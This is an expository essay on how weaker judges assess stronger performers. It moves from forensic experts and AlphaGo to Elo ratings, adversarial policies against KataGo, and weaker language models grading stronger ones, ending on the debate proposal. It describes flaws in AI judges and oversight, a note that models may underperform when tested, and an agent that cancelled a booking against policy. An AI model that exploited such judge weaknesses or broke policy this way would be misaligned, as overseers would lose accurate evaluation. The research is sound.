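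The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a related claim in their book *Rethinking Expertise*. They argue that people can reliably judge those who know less about a subject than they do, but not those who know more, and call the reliable kind *downward discrimination*. Imagine 20 questions in order of difficulty, where a person at level *n* can answer the easiest *n* of them. If a judge at level *j* can confirm only the answers they already know, a performer at level *p* receives a confirmed score of

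$$\min(p,j)$$

A judge at level 9 can tell a level 4 performer from a level 7 performer. But the judge can't confirm skill above their own level, so performers at levels 12 and 18 both get a confirmed score of 9. The judge may suspect that both know more but can't say which is better.

The claim is too strong if it also covers judging experts by visible results, such as whether a repaired car starts. Collins and Evans also accept that connoisseurs, such as art critics, can judge work they couldn't produce. But critics have usually spent years looking at paintings, and few jurors have any such experience with fingerprints.

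### Expert witnesses

*In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) describes experiments on how laypeople judge forensic gait analysts, who compare the way a suspect moves with footage of the offender. The researchers described witnesses who were strong or weak on criteria such as training, accuracy and agreement with other experts. Fifty people eligible for jury service gave the strong witness an average persuasiveness rating of 88.4 out of 100, and another 50 gave the weak one 15.4. Australian magistrates gave average ratings of 64.5 and 8.6. So laypeople can use information about these criteria when they have it, but they often don't get it in real trials.

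In other laboratory studies, people thought well of both good and poor expert evidence, and a witness's likeability affected how persuasive people found the witness. Misapplied forensic science contributed to more than half of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. That figure shows how much harm bad evidence can do, but it doesn't measure how often juries believe such evidence, because it includes only wrongful convictions.

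Martire identifies three things that laypeople tend to overlook. They seldom ask whether a technique works at all, and only about 8 percent of the magistrates' requests for more information were about this. They prefer witnesses who sound certain, although real experts usually mention limitations. They also fail to notice when a witness testifies outside their own field.

Martire illustrates the last mistake with the 1992 film *My Cousin Vinny*. Mona Lisa Vito, an out-of-work hairdresser who has worked in her father's garage, impresses the court by spotting a trick question about a 1955 Chevrolet. She then identifies a car from a photograph of its tyre marks, although she has just said that she is no expert on them. In 2017 the US deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, praised her to forensic scientists as a witness who needed no known error rate. Nobody in the film tests whether she can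 identify cars from tyre marks. The prosecution's tyre expert later agrees with her, which is better evidence for her identification than her knowledge of Chevrolets is.

Jurors also respond to how an expert comes across. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) lists the expert's education and satisfaction with the explanation among the predictors of perceived expertise and verdicts. In *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025), the weight people gave expert testimony depended partly on how similar they felt to the expert. A clear explanation may help jurors find errors, but an expert can also explain a worthless technique clearly.

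The review *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* (Martire, Neal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "show-it" from "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are. Pole-vaulting is a show-it performance because everyone can see whether the vaulter clears the bar, while estimating a time of death is a know-it performance because the pathologist may never learn whether the estimate was right. The review recommends taking more care when judging know-it performances, including looking for evidence that the method works and that the particular expert applies it accurately.

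### Letting institutions do the judging

Levy would give up the search for rules that let novices choose between experts. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions outside their field, and regard the results as unreliable. A novice who decides whether climate scientists are too dependent on each other is doing much the same with even less training. Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, while someone who trusts a climate-sceptic institute will trust its prizewinners. Telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help, because both already check them.

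This argument is convincing for disputes where each side has its own experts, journals and prizes. It is less convincing where people can see the results. If a car still won't start after a repair, the driver can change mechanics without first trusting the right institution. Levy concedes that "trust well" is not very useful advice, and would rather change the options people choose from. When trade grew beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's reputation, so societies developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar arrangements that make reliable experts easier to find than charlatans.

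Grundmann, who also relies on institutions, is more confident that laypeople can tell when science breaks its own standards. These include rewarding critical thinking and staying open to competing positions. Journalists can help by reporting breaches like Soviet biology's adoption of Lysenko's doctrines. A layperson may find spotting such a breach easier than assessing a theory, but Levy would say they still have to decide which journalists to believe.

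An institution, unlike a juror, can test experts on questions with known answers. It could give a fingerprint examiner 100 pairs of prints, each pair from two different people, and count the false matches. A juror who knows nothing about fingerprints can understand the result. The test has to be large, because even an examiner who makes no mistakes on 100 pairs could have an error rate of 3 percent. Courts relied on fingerprint comparison for decades, yet Martire notes that researchers did not validate it until 2011.

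Someone also has to require that experts' methods be tested. From 1923, the standard in American courts was whether a scientific method was generally accepted in its own field, which is a weak safeguard if everyone in the field makes a living from the method. Since 1993, federal judges have also had to consider testing and error rates, but they have applied these criteria inconsistently. Courts still admit bite-mark comparisons, even though a presidential advisory council concluded in 2016 that the technique is far from accurate. The trial judges who decide what a jury may hear are usually laypeople in forensic science.

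Researchers could help the valve patient by randomly assigning similar patients to early surgery or to waiting, then counting how many in each group were alive five years later. The patient could understand that result without being able to follow either cardiologist's argument, but would still have to trust that the researchers counted honestly.

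## Go and chess players facing programs stronger than any human

Programs have overtaken the best people at both Go and chess, so the strongest human players have had to judge performers better than themselves. The results soon showed whether they were right. A game of Go takes an afternoon and nobody disputes who won, whereas a trial of heart surgery takes years to produce a result that the valve patient can read. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more of the board than their opponent and to capture the opponent's stones.

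### Lee Sedol's estimates

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, who could judge AlphaGo from the Fan Hui games. According to the encyclopedia entry *AlphaGo versus Fan Hui*, Lee thought the program had reached top amateur level but not professional level. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, by the Associated Press reporter Youkyung Lee (2016), reports that in February 2016 he put it only slightly below himself. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both implied that he would win, and he predicted a score of 5–0 or 4–1.

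Other professionals agreed. From the Fan Hui games they gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. If the chance was 10 percent and the games were independent, AlphaGo would win at least four of the five with probability

$$5\times 0.1^4\times 0.9+0.1^5\approx 0.0005$$

AlphaGo won the March 2016 match four games to one. If the professionals had been right, the odds of that result would have been about one in 2,000, which is good reason to think they were wrong rather than that Lee was unlucky.

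They may have read the October games correctly. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who commentated on the match, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox and too simple. But AlphaGo kept training for months afterwards, and Lee thought it had not had enough time to improve. Even its developers were unsure how strong it had become. Chris Maddison, who contributed to the program, told the University of Toronto that the Fan Hui games were their only reference point. The October version never played Lee, so we can't tell how much of the error came from misjudging that version and how much from failing to track its improvement.

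The day before the match, Lee became less confident. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that he had heard an explanation of how AlphaGo worked and said it might have acquired some human intuition. Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*, reports that he now thought he might lose a game if he made a human mistake. Learning how AlphaGo worked made his estimate more accurate, but it was still far too optimistic.

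The misjudgement probably hurt Lee's play. Redmond thinks Lee chose an unusual opening in the first game to confuse the program, got into trouble because he didn't know the opening well, and then missed a strong reply because he wasn't treating AlphaGo like a top human player. After losing the second game, Lee said he had found "no weakness" in AlphaGo's play (*AI beats human Go grandmaster... again (Update)*, 2016). He won the fourth game and said after the match that people could still challenge AlphaGo (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). That was a fair judgement of the version he had just beaten once, but it soon went out of date. By early January 2017 a newer version had won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and that May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0.

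### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally make this kind of move closer to the edge. One English-language commentator said he had thought it was a mistake, and Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some viewers thought it must be a glitch. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who had been playing AlphaGo and advising its developers in the months since it beat him, was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the others on the board.

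Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. AlphaGo used a network that imitated human experts to decide which moves to examine first. It then searched possible continuations and could override the network if an unlikely move led to better positions, as it did here.

After AlphaGo won, people treated move 37 as a work of genius. The win is only weak evidence that it was, because one move is a small part of a game. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, and that Lee then played a few slack moves. KataGo, a strong later program that anyone can download, provides a better check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one preliminary exchange.

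Other surprising moves also suggest that a move's strangeness is a poor guide to its quality. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that also had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and it helped him win. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that a move AlphaGo played early in the fifth game looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game, but the result didn't settle which it was.

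Experts also had trouble telling who was ahead, even Redmond, who could follow the game far better than almost anyone watching. Towards the end of the first game he still called it "very close", while Hassabis was already sure that AlphaGo was winning, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. Lee resigned soon afterwards.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

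A spectator who understood none of this could still have bet correctly on AlphaGo in the third game. Yudkowsky discusses this kind of confidence in *Belief in Intelligence*. He believes that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is a brilliant chess player, but can't predict his moves. If Kasparov played a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky could only guess the best move using his own modest knowledge of chess, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief about Kasparov might therefore seem to have no content.

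Yudkowsky can still predict from this belief that Kasparov will probably beat Mr. G, and he can be confident of that result while having little idea of the moves that will produce it. This uncertainty is part of facing a stronger player, since anyone who could always predict Kasparov's next move could play it themselves and would be just as good.

You can also be sure that a pinball will end up at the bottom of the machine without predicting its bounces, because nearly every sequence of bounces ends there. Very few sequences of chess moves beat a grandmaster, so confidence in Kasparov needs a different basis, which for a weak player is his record. But records go out of date. Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later by 3.5 points to 2.5, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts.

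### Turning results into ratings

Elo ratings turn a record into a numerical prediction. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose a chess player rated 1500 faces two programs, one rated 2800 and the other 3600. Based on these ratings, the player can expect to score one point in about 1,800 games against the weaker program and one in about 178,000 against the stronger. In a weekend of play, the player will almost certainly lose every game to both, and so will learn nothing about which program is better.

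A match between the two programs quickly shows which is stronger. They are 800 Elo points apart, so the stronger one has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. After ten games, the player can tell which is better from the score without understanding any of the moves. Researchers now also rate language models from contests between them, and some measure the gap between an AI system and its overseer in Elo points.

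Ratings also change as players do. After each game, a player's new rating is

$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K(S-E)$$

where *S* is the actual score, *E* the expected score and *K* a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If *K* is 20, the 1500 player loses about a hundredth of a point for losing to the 2800 program, and a hundred times less for losing to the 3600 one. If the 3600 program lost to the 2800 one, it would drop almost 20 points. Results that everyone expected hardly matter, but a run of surprises soon corrects a rating that is out of date.

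The same arithmetic shows why Lee could learn so little from AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui. A program 400 points stronger than Fan Hui would win all five games about 62 percent of the time, and one 800 points stronger would do so about 95 percent of the time. The score is consistent with either gap, so Lee had to judge the program's strength from its moves. A few games against someone nearer Lee's strength would have been more informative.

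Ratings can also compare players from different groups only if games link those groups. Before the match with Lee, AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which showed that it was far better than they were but not how it compared with Lee. Maddison said it's hard to know whether results between programs are accurate until a program plays a person. Strong programs may share weaknesses that only a different kind of opponent will exploit.

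### A champion that loses to a poor player

An Elo rating expresses skill as a single number, so the gap between two players' ratings summarises many smaller differences. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character imagines these differences as many small arrows that mostly point the same way, weighted by the positions likely to arise when the two players meet. The weights matter because an opponent can change them by steering the game into rare positions.

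Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to do this to KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Each adversary learned by playing KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to see how it would respond. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without searching ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing its turn while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

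The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games, although a search that long takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

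Yet human amateurs have beaten the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats any amateur who plays normally. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because winning 97.3 percent of games against KataGo requires a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, while losing to amateurs requires a rating below theirs.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A spectator relying on that estimate would have had just as little warning.

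One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 percent of games. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs. Programs trained in similar ways can share a blind spot, so KataGo's agreement about move 37 is weaker evidence than it looks.

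KataGo's developers tried to repair it. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50 percent more training. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. The repair meant that the attack needed more training, and the researchers think that training KataGo much longer on such positions might make the attack impractical.

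Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. To see how a record can hide one, suppose that a program scores 99 percent against ordinary opponents and 3 percent against those who know a trick, and that one opponent in 1,000 knows it. Its average score is

$$0.999\times 0.99+0.001\times 0.03\approx 0.989$$

The trick lowers the average by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. A rating averages over the opponents a program has met, so it can't show where the program's ability stops. This hardly matters to someone who wants advice on an ordinary game, where KataGo is still far better than any person, but it matters a great deal if an opponent gets to choose the position.

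### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A person who learned some of what a stronger player knows would depend less on ratings to judge that player. Fan Hui rose from 633rd in the world to the 300s during the months he spent playing AlphaGo. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang saying that the program had affected more or less every player. But players who study a program's games may mostly notice ideas they already have names for.

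Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that people did not have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without seeing human games. Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and looked for a set of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that at every step *t*

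$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

where the plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign the worse one. Whatever *v* measures is at least as strong in the preferred line, so it may be part of the reason for the choice. The researchers call it a concept, even though it comes without a name or description.

Many of these concepts were familiar or useless. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, trained on examples of it, improved on new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games too well. To find difficult positions, they looked for ones where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the better one would score only about 61 percent against the other.

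Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
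|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmasters called such ideas clever but also unnatural and hard to spot.

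The evidence that the four grandmasters learned the concepts is fairly weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the four may only have learned to look for odd moves, though they think players this experienced do that anyway. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero did include a comparison, and that version learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

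Other research suggests that people may be able to follow only part of what such networks do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that improve its play.

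Learning from a stronger player also means learning its mistakes. The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's solutions, because its results show that it plays better than they do. KataGo's results were just as convincing in 2022, but a student who learned from it how to judge a large ring of stones would have felt almost certain of winning until the move before the ring was captured.

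## Weaker language models ranking stronger ones

Unlike a game of chess or Go, most of the work people give language models does not end in a win, loss or draw. Developers compare models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. When there is no answer key, they often have another language model grade the work. If the model under test is the strongest available, any other model that grades it is weaker.

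### Why easy questions can't separate strong models

Suppose that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. On questions of difficulty 0, a model of ability 3 scores 95.3 percent and a model of ability 5 scores 99.3 percent. On questions of difficulty 4, they score 27 and 73 percent.

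If two models' true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected gap between them reaches the usual 95 percent standard of confidence after each has answered about this many questions:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting the gap between the two models about half the time takes about 120 questions at difficulty 0 but only about 7 at difficulty 4. Raising the difficulty further doesn't help, because at difficulty 8 both models fail nearly every question and the test again needs about 120. Detecting the gap four times in five takes about twice as many questions.

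A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score close to the maximum. Developers then need harder questions, and somebody has to know the answers.

### Random mistakes and biased ones

Suppose a judge marks the answers and gets 30 percent of them wrong at random. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores 0.3 + 0.4*p*. At difficulty 4 the two models score 41 and 59 percent instead of 27 and 73, and the number of questions needed rises from 7 to about 54. At difficulty 0 it rises from 120 to about 6,200. A poor judge therefore increases the number of questions needed most on an easy test, but with enough questions the random mistakes average out and the stronger model ranks first.

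This changes if the judge's mistakes favour models that resemble it. Suppose the weaker model comes from the judge's own family. At difficulty 4, the judge passes 30 percent of the weaker model's wrong answers, fails 30 percent of the stronger model's right answers and marks everything else correctly. It marks only 22 percent of all answers wrongly, fewer than the random judge, but the weaker model scores 49 percent and the stronger one 51 percent. If the 30 percent becomes 35, the weaker model leads by 52 to 48. After about 780 questions each, that lead would be statistically significant, and more questions would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong order.

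*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this bias in real judges when one model's answers serve as the key for marking others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. Such a judge may also underrate models much better than itself, as the weak students who marked grammar tests at Cornell did with better students. The paper recommends measuring each judge's errors on each model using questions with known answers.

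Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Because the ten judges share errors, they are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and at the same correlation a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. A researcher who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better without adequate evidence in up to 28 percent of comparisons.

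The most accurate judges made even more closely related errors, including judges from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already reported that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. So a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than it seems, and may become even less useful as models improve.

### Questions that a computer can mark

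*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids a judge's bias in marking by having a computer do the marking. Language models set each other questions, all of which ask what a short computer program will print. The model that sets the question doesn't need to know the answer, because a computer runs the program to get it. One example is to find the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143. Anyone can write that as one line of code, and a computer prints 111 at once, but working it out without running the code takes some number theory.

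The game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, every model writes a program and nine wrong answers. The program must run without errors and differ enough from the model's earlier ones. A model that fails three times sets no question that round. All the models, including the setter, then try every question, choosing among the right answer and three of the wrong ones. The researchers repeat this with different wrong answers until the standard error of each model's success rate is below 5 percentage points. They offer the models a point for each valid question and each correct answer, and tell them to write questions that they can answer but their opponents can't.

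The researchers rank the models by treating each question as a match between every pair of them. The model with the higher success rate wins, and a difference of less than 5 percentage points is a draw. They turn these results into ratings with TrueSkill, which works much like Elo but also records how uncertain each rating is. Every model starts at 25 with a large uncertainty, which shrinks as results come in.

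Four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) first played a game in which they set questions. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered those questions without setting any. Sonnet 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.5, and the ranking hardly changed when the stronger models also set questions.

This is good evidence that weaker models can produce a test that ranks stronger ones, but the case was fairly easy. In the full game with all six models, Sonnet 4 finished with a rating of 30.7, Sonnet 3.5 with 25.7, and the best of the four weaker models with 24.7. So the four weaker models separated a model far above them from one only slightly above the best of them. They might have failed if both models had been far above them.

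The method works because a computer supplies the answers, so a model can write a test that is too hard for it to pass. Haiku 3.5 wrote no questions that it could answer reliably, yet it was relatively better at writing hard questions than at answering them. Its questions would have been nearly useless if it had also had to mark the answers. The same approach would work for other tasks with checkable answers, but not for writing a poem or giving most legal advice.

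Automatic marking doesn't remove bias from the choice of questions. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the setter could answer, models tended to do best on the questions they had set themselves. The filter explains part of this, since it removes questions the setter did badly on. A more serious problem is that all the setters might share a blind spot, and then none of them would write a question that exposes it. Strong Go programs shared a blind spot for years. A model that can run code would also get every question right without any reasoning. Any model may perform below its ability when tested, so a score is only a lower bound on that ability.

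### Models judging their successors

When models saturate a benchmark, evaluators can examine how they solve the easy questions instead of writing harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a model can judge its successors this way. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and called a question easy if the three strongest models of one half-year all answered it correctly. One of those three then judged the next half-year's models. The researchers showed it only the new models' correct solutions to easy questions, usually with their reasoning and any tool use. They used its verdicts to predict the new models' ability on the harder questions. They measured that ability with a version of the formula above that also allows for guessing.

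Every solution the judges saw was correct, so correctness scores could not distinguish the models. The baseline prediction for each new model was the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 1.37. The error was 1.01 when judges rated one solution at a time from 1 to 10, and 0.26 when they saw two solutions and picked the one they thought came from the more capable model. A typical pairwise prediction was off by about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline.

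To turn preferences into estimates of ability, the researchers first had the judge compare older models whose abilities they had already measured. This gave them its sensitivity *k*, which is how strongly its preferences respond to a gap in ability. If the odds that the judge prefers new model *m* to older model *r* are *O*, the estimate for the new model is

$$\hat{\theta}_m=\theta_r+\frac{\ln O}{k}$$

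If the judge picks the new model 73 percent of the time, ln *O* is 1. For a judge with a sensitivity of 1, this implies that the new model is one unit above the older one. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 is worse at noticing gaps, so the same preference implies a gap of two units.

In one example, two models correctly answered a physics question. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, relied on a standard result, while the much stronger glm-5.2 derived it. The judge gave both solutions 6 out of 10. In a direct comparison, it chose glm-5.2 whichever solution came first and praised the derivation's rigour, but missed an error in it. The judge relied on the presence of a full derivation, which a weaker model could also learn to write. Judges seem to detect more than length, because predictions from simple features such as length, tool use and word choice had an error of 0.86.

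The method failed badly in early 2025 with the arrival of the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In mathematics, judges from late 2024 rated five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for those five and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. Among older models, the way a model solved problems had correlated with its ability, but this pattern did not hold for the new models. The judges were therefore least accurate when ability jumped, which is when a developer would most want an accurate estimate.

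Pairwise judging was also unreliable in mathematics more generally, where it beat the baseline in only two of five half-years. It did best in coding and cybersecurity. More evidence didn't always help, and in at least one case the pairwise predictions got worse as the judge read more solutions, which is what one would expect from a biased judge.

Within the range tested, pairwise predictions did not get worse when the new models were further ahead. But the judges were only half a year behind the models they judged. In coding, the best model of early 2026 was about 0.8 units above the best of late 2025, which means it would succeed roughly 69 percent of the time on a question where the older model had a 50 percent chance. These results are little evidence of how well a model could judge a system that almost always succeeds on questions the judge almost always gets wrong.

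### Choosing between the best

Developers rarely need help telling an excellent model from a poor one, but they often have to choose between two good ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether judges can tell good models apart, using 25 AI agents that served simulated customers of a shop and an airline. These agents are language models that can look up and change a company's records. Judges scored the transcripts, and the researchers compared the scores with a mostly automatic check of whether each agent had completed the customer's task.

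All four judges recovered the broad order of the agents, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Among the top 11 agents, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.51, and none was statistically significant. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the worse one higher less than 1 percent of the time. For closer pairs, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

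Some of those apparent errors may not be errors, because the success rates are uncertain too. The best two agents succeeded on 87 and 84 percent of tasks. Establishing which is better would take more than 1,000 tasks each by the formula for *n*, but the pool contained only 164.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, another judge, could do the tasks about as well as the best agents but still couldn't put the top 11 in order, so the difficulty was not that the judges were too weak. GPT-5.4 completed only 77 percent of the tasks as an agent but ranked the 25 agents as well as any other judge. A judge can evidently be somewhat less able than the best performers and still get the broad order right.

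Both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave the top three places to agents built on GPT models, which ranked third, seventh and ninth by success rate. The most successful agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, came fourth with one judge and ninth with the other. The GPT agents' style apparently raised their rankings with both judges. Compared with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 also favored Claude agents over the others by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference. But the same difference would appear if GPT-5.5 scored Claude agents too low, and GPT-5.5 ranked the best Claude agents further below their places by success rate than Opus 4.8 did.

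Averaging the four judges' scores left the error on close pairs at 31 percent, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge decline to rank two agents whose scores were too close reduced its error to about 15 percent, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

The judging criteria also made a large difference. When three people rated how satisfying the conversations were, the agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 they rated as satisfying (57.5 percent). The failure rate in the whole sample was almost the same, at 57.3 percent, so a satisfying conversation did not indicate whether the agent had done the job. The main judges could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, and they were told to prioritize policy and results. The agent had failed in 20 percent of the conversations they approved, compared with 40 percent overall.

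### When a stricter judge is no better

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a judge improves when it can also read the company's rules, using 2,160 conversations from the same kinds of shop and airline tasks. The agents were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, so it was never stronger than the agent. When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2 percent of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent. In one case, an airline agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

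Two people then assessed 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when it should have changed nothing. They found 55 conversations correct in every respect. Im also tried stronger judges on these 120, with and without the policy document:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
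|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the agents, stricter but worse at telling good work from bad. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations (73 percent), up from 20 percent without it. The two people had found 53 conversations in which the agent was wrong about whether or how to change the database, and the share of these that Sol failed rose from 64 percent to 96 percent. A judge that failed every conversation would have no gap between these two rates, and Sol's gap fell from 44 percentage points to 23.

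The simple rule in the last row of the table uses no language model. It fails a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the rule needs someone to say in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the judges didn't have this information. The human standard has weaknesses too. Im and a colleague were the two assessors, and they at first agreed only 65 percent of the time on whether the agent had followed the policy.

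The rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. An evaluator has to know the right change to catch these errors.

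## Weak judges who hear two strong models argue

A judge that grades an AI agent's work alone has to find the agent's mistakes itself. It might do better if a second, equally capable model were rewarded for pointing them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two copies of a strong model answer a question and take turns making short statements. A weaker judge, ideally a person, then decides which copy gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Afterwards, the developer can use the model's first answer without holding a debate, because training should have made the model unlikely to give answers that would lose one.

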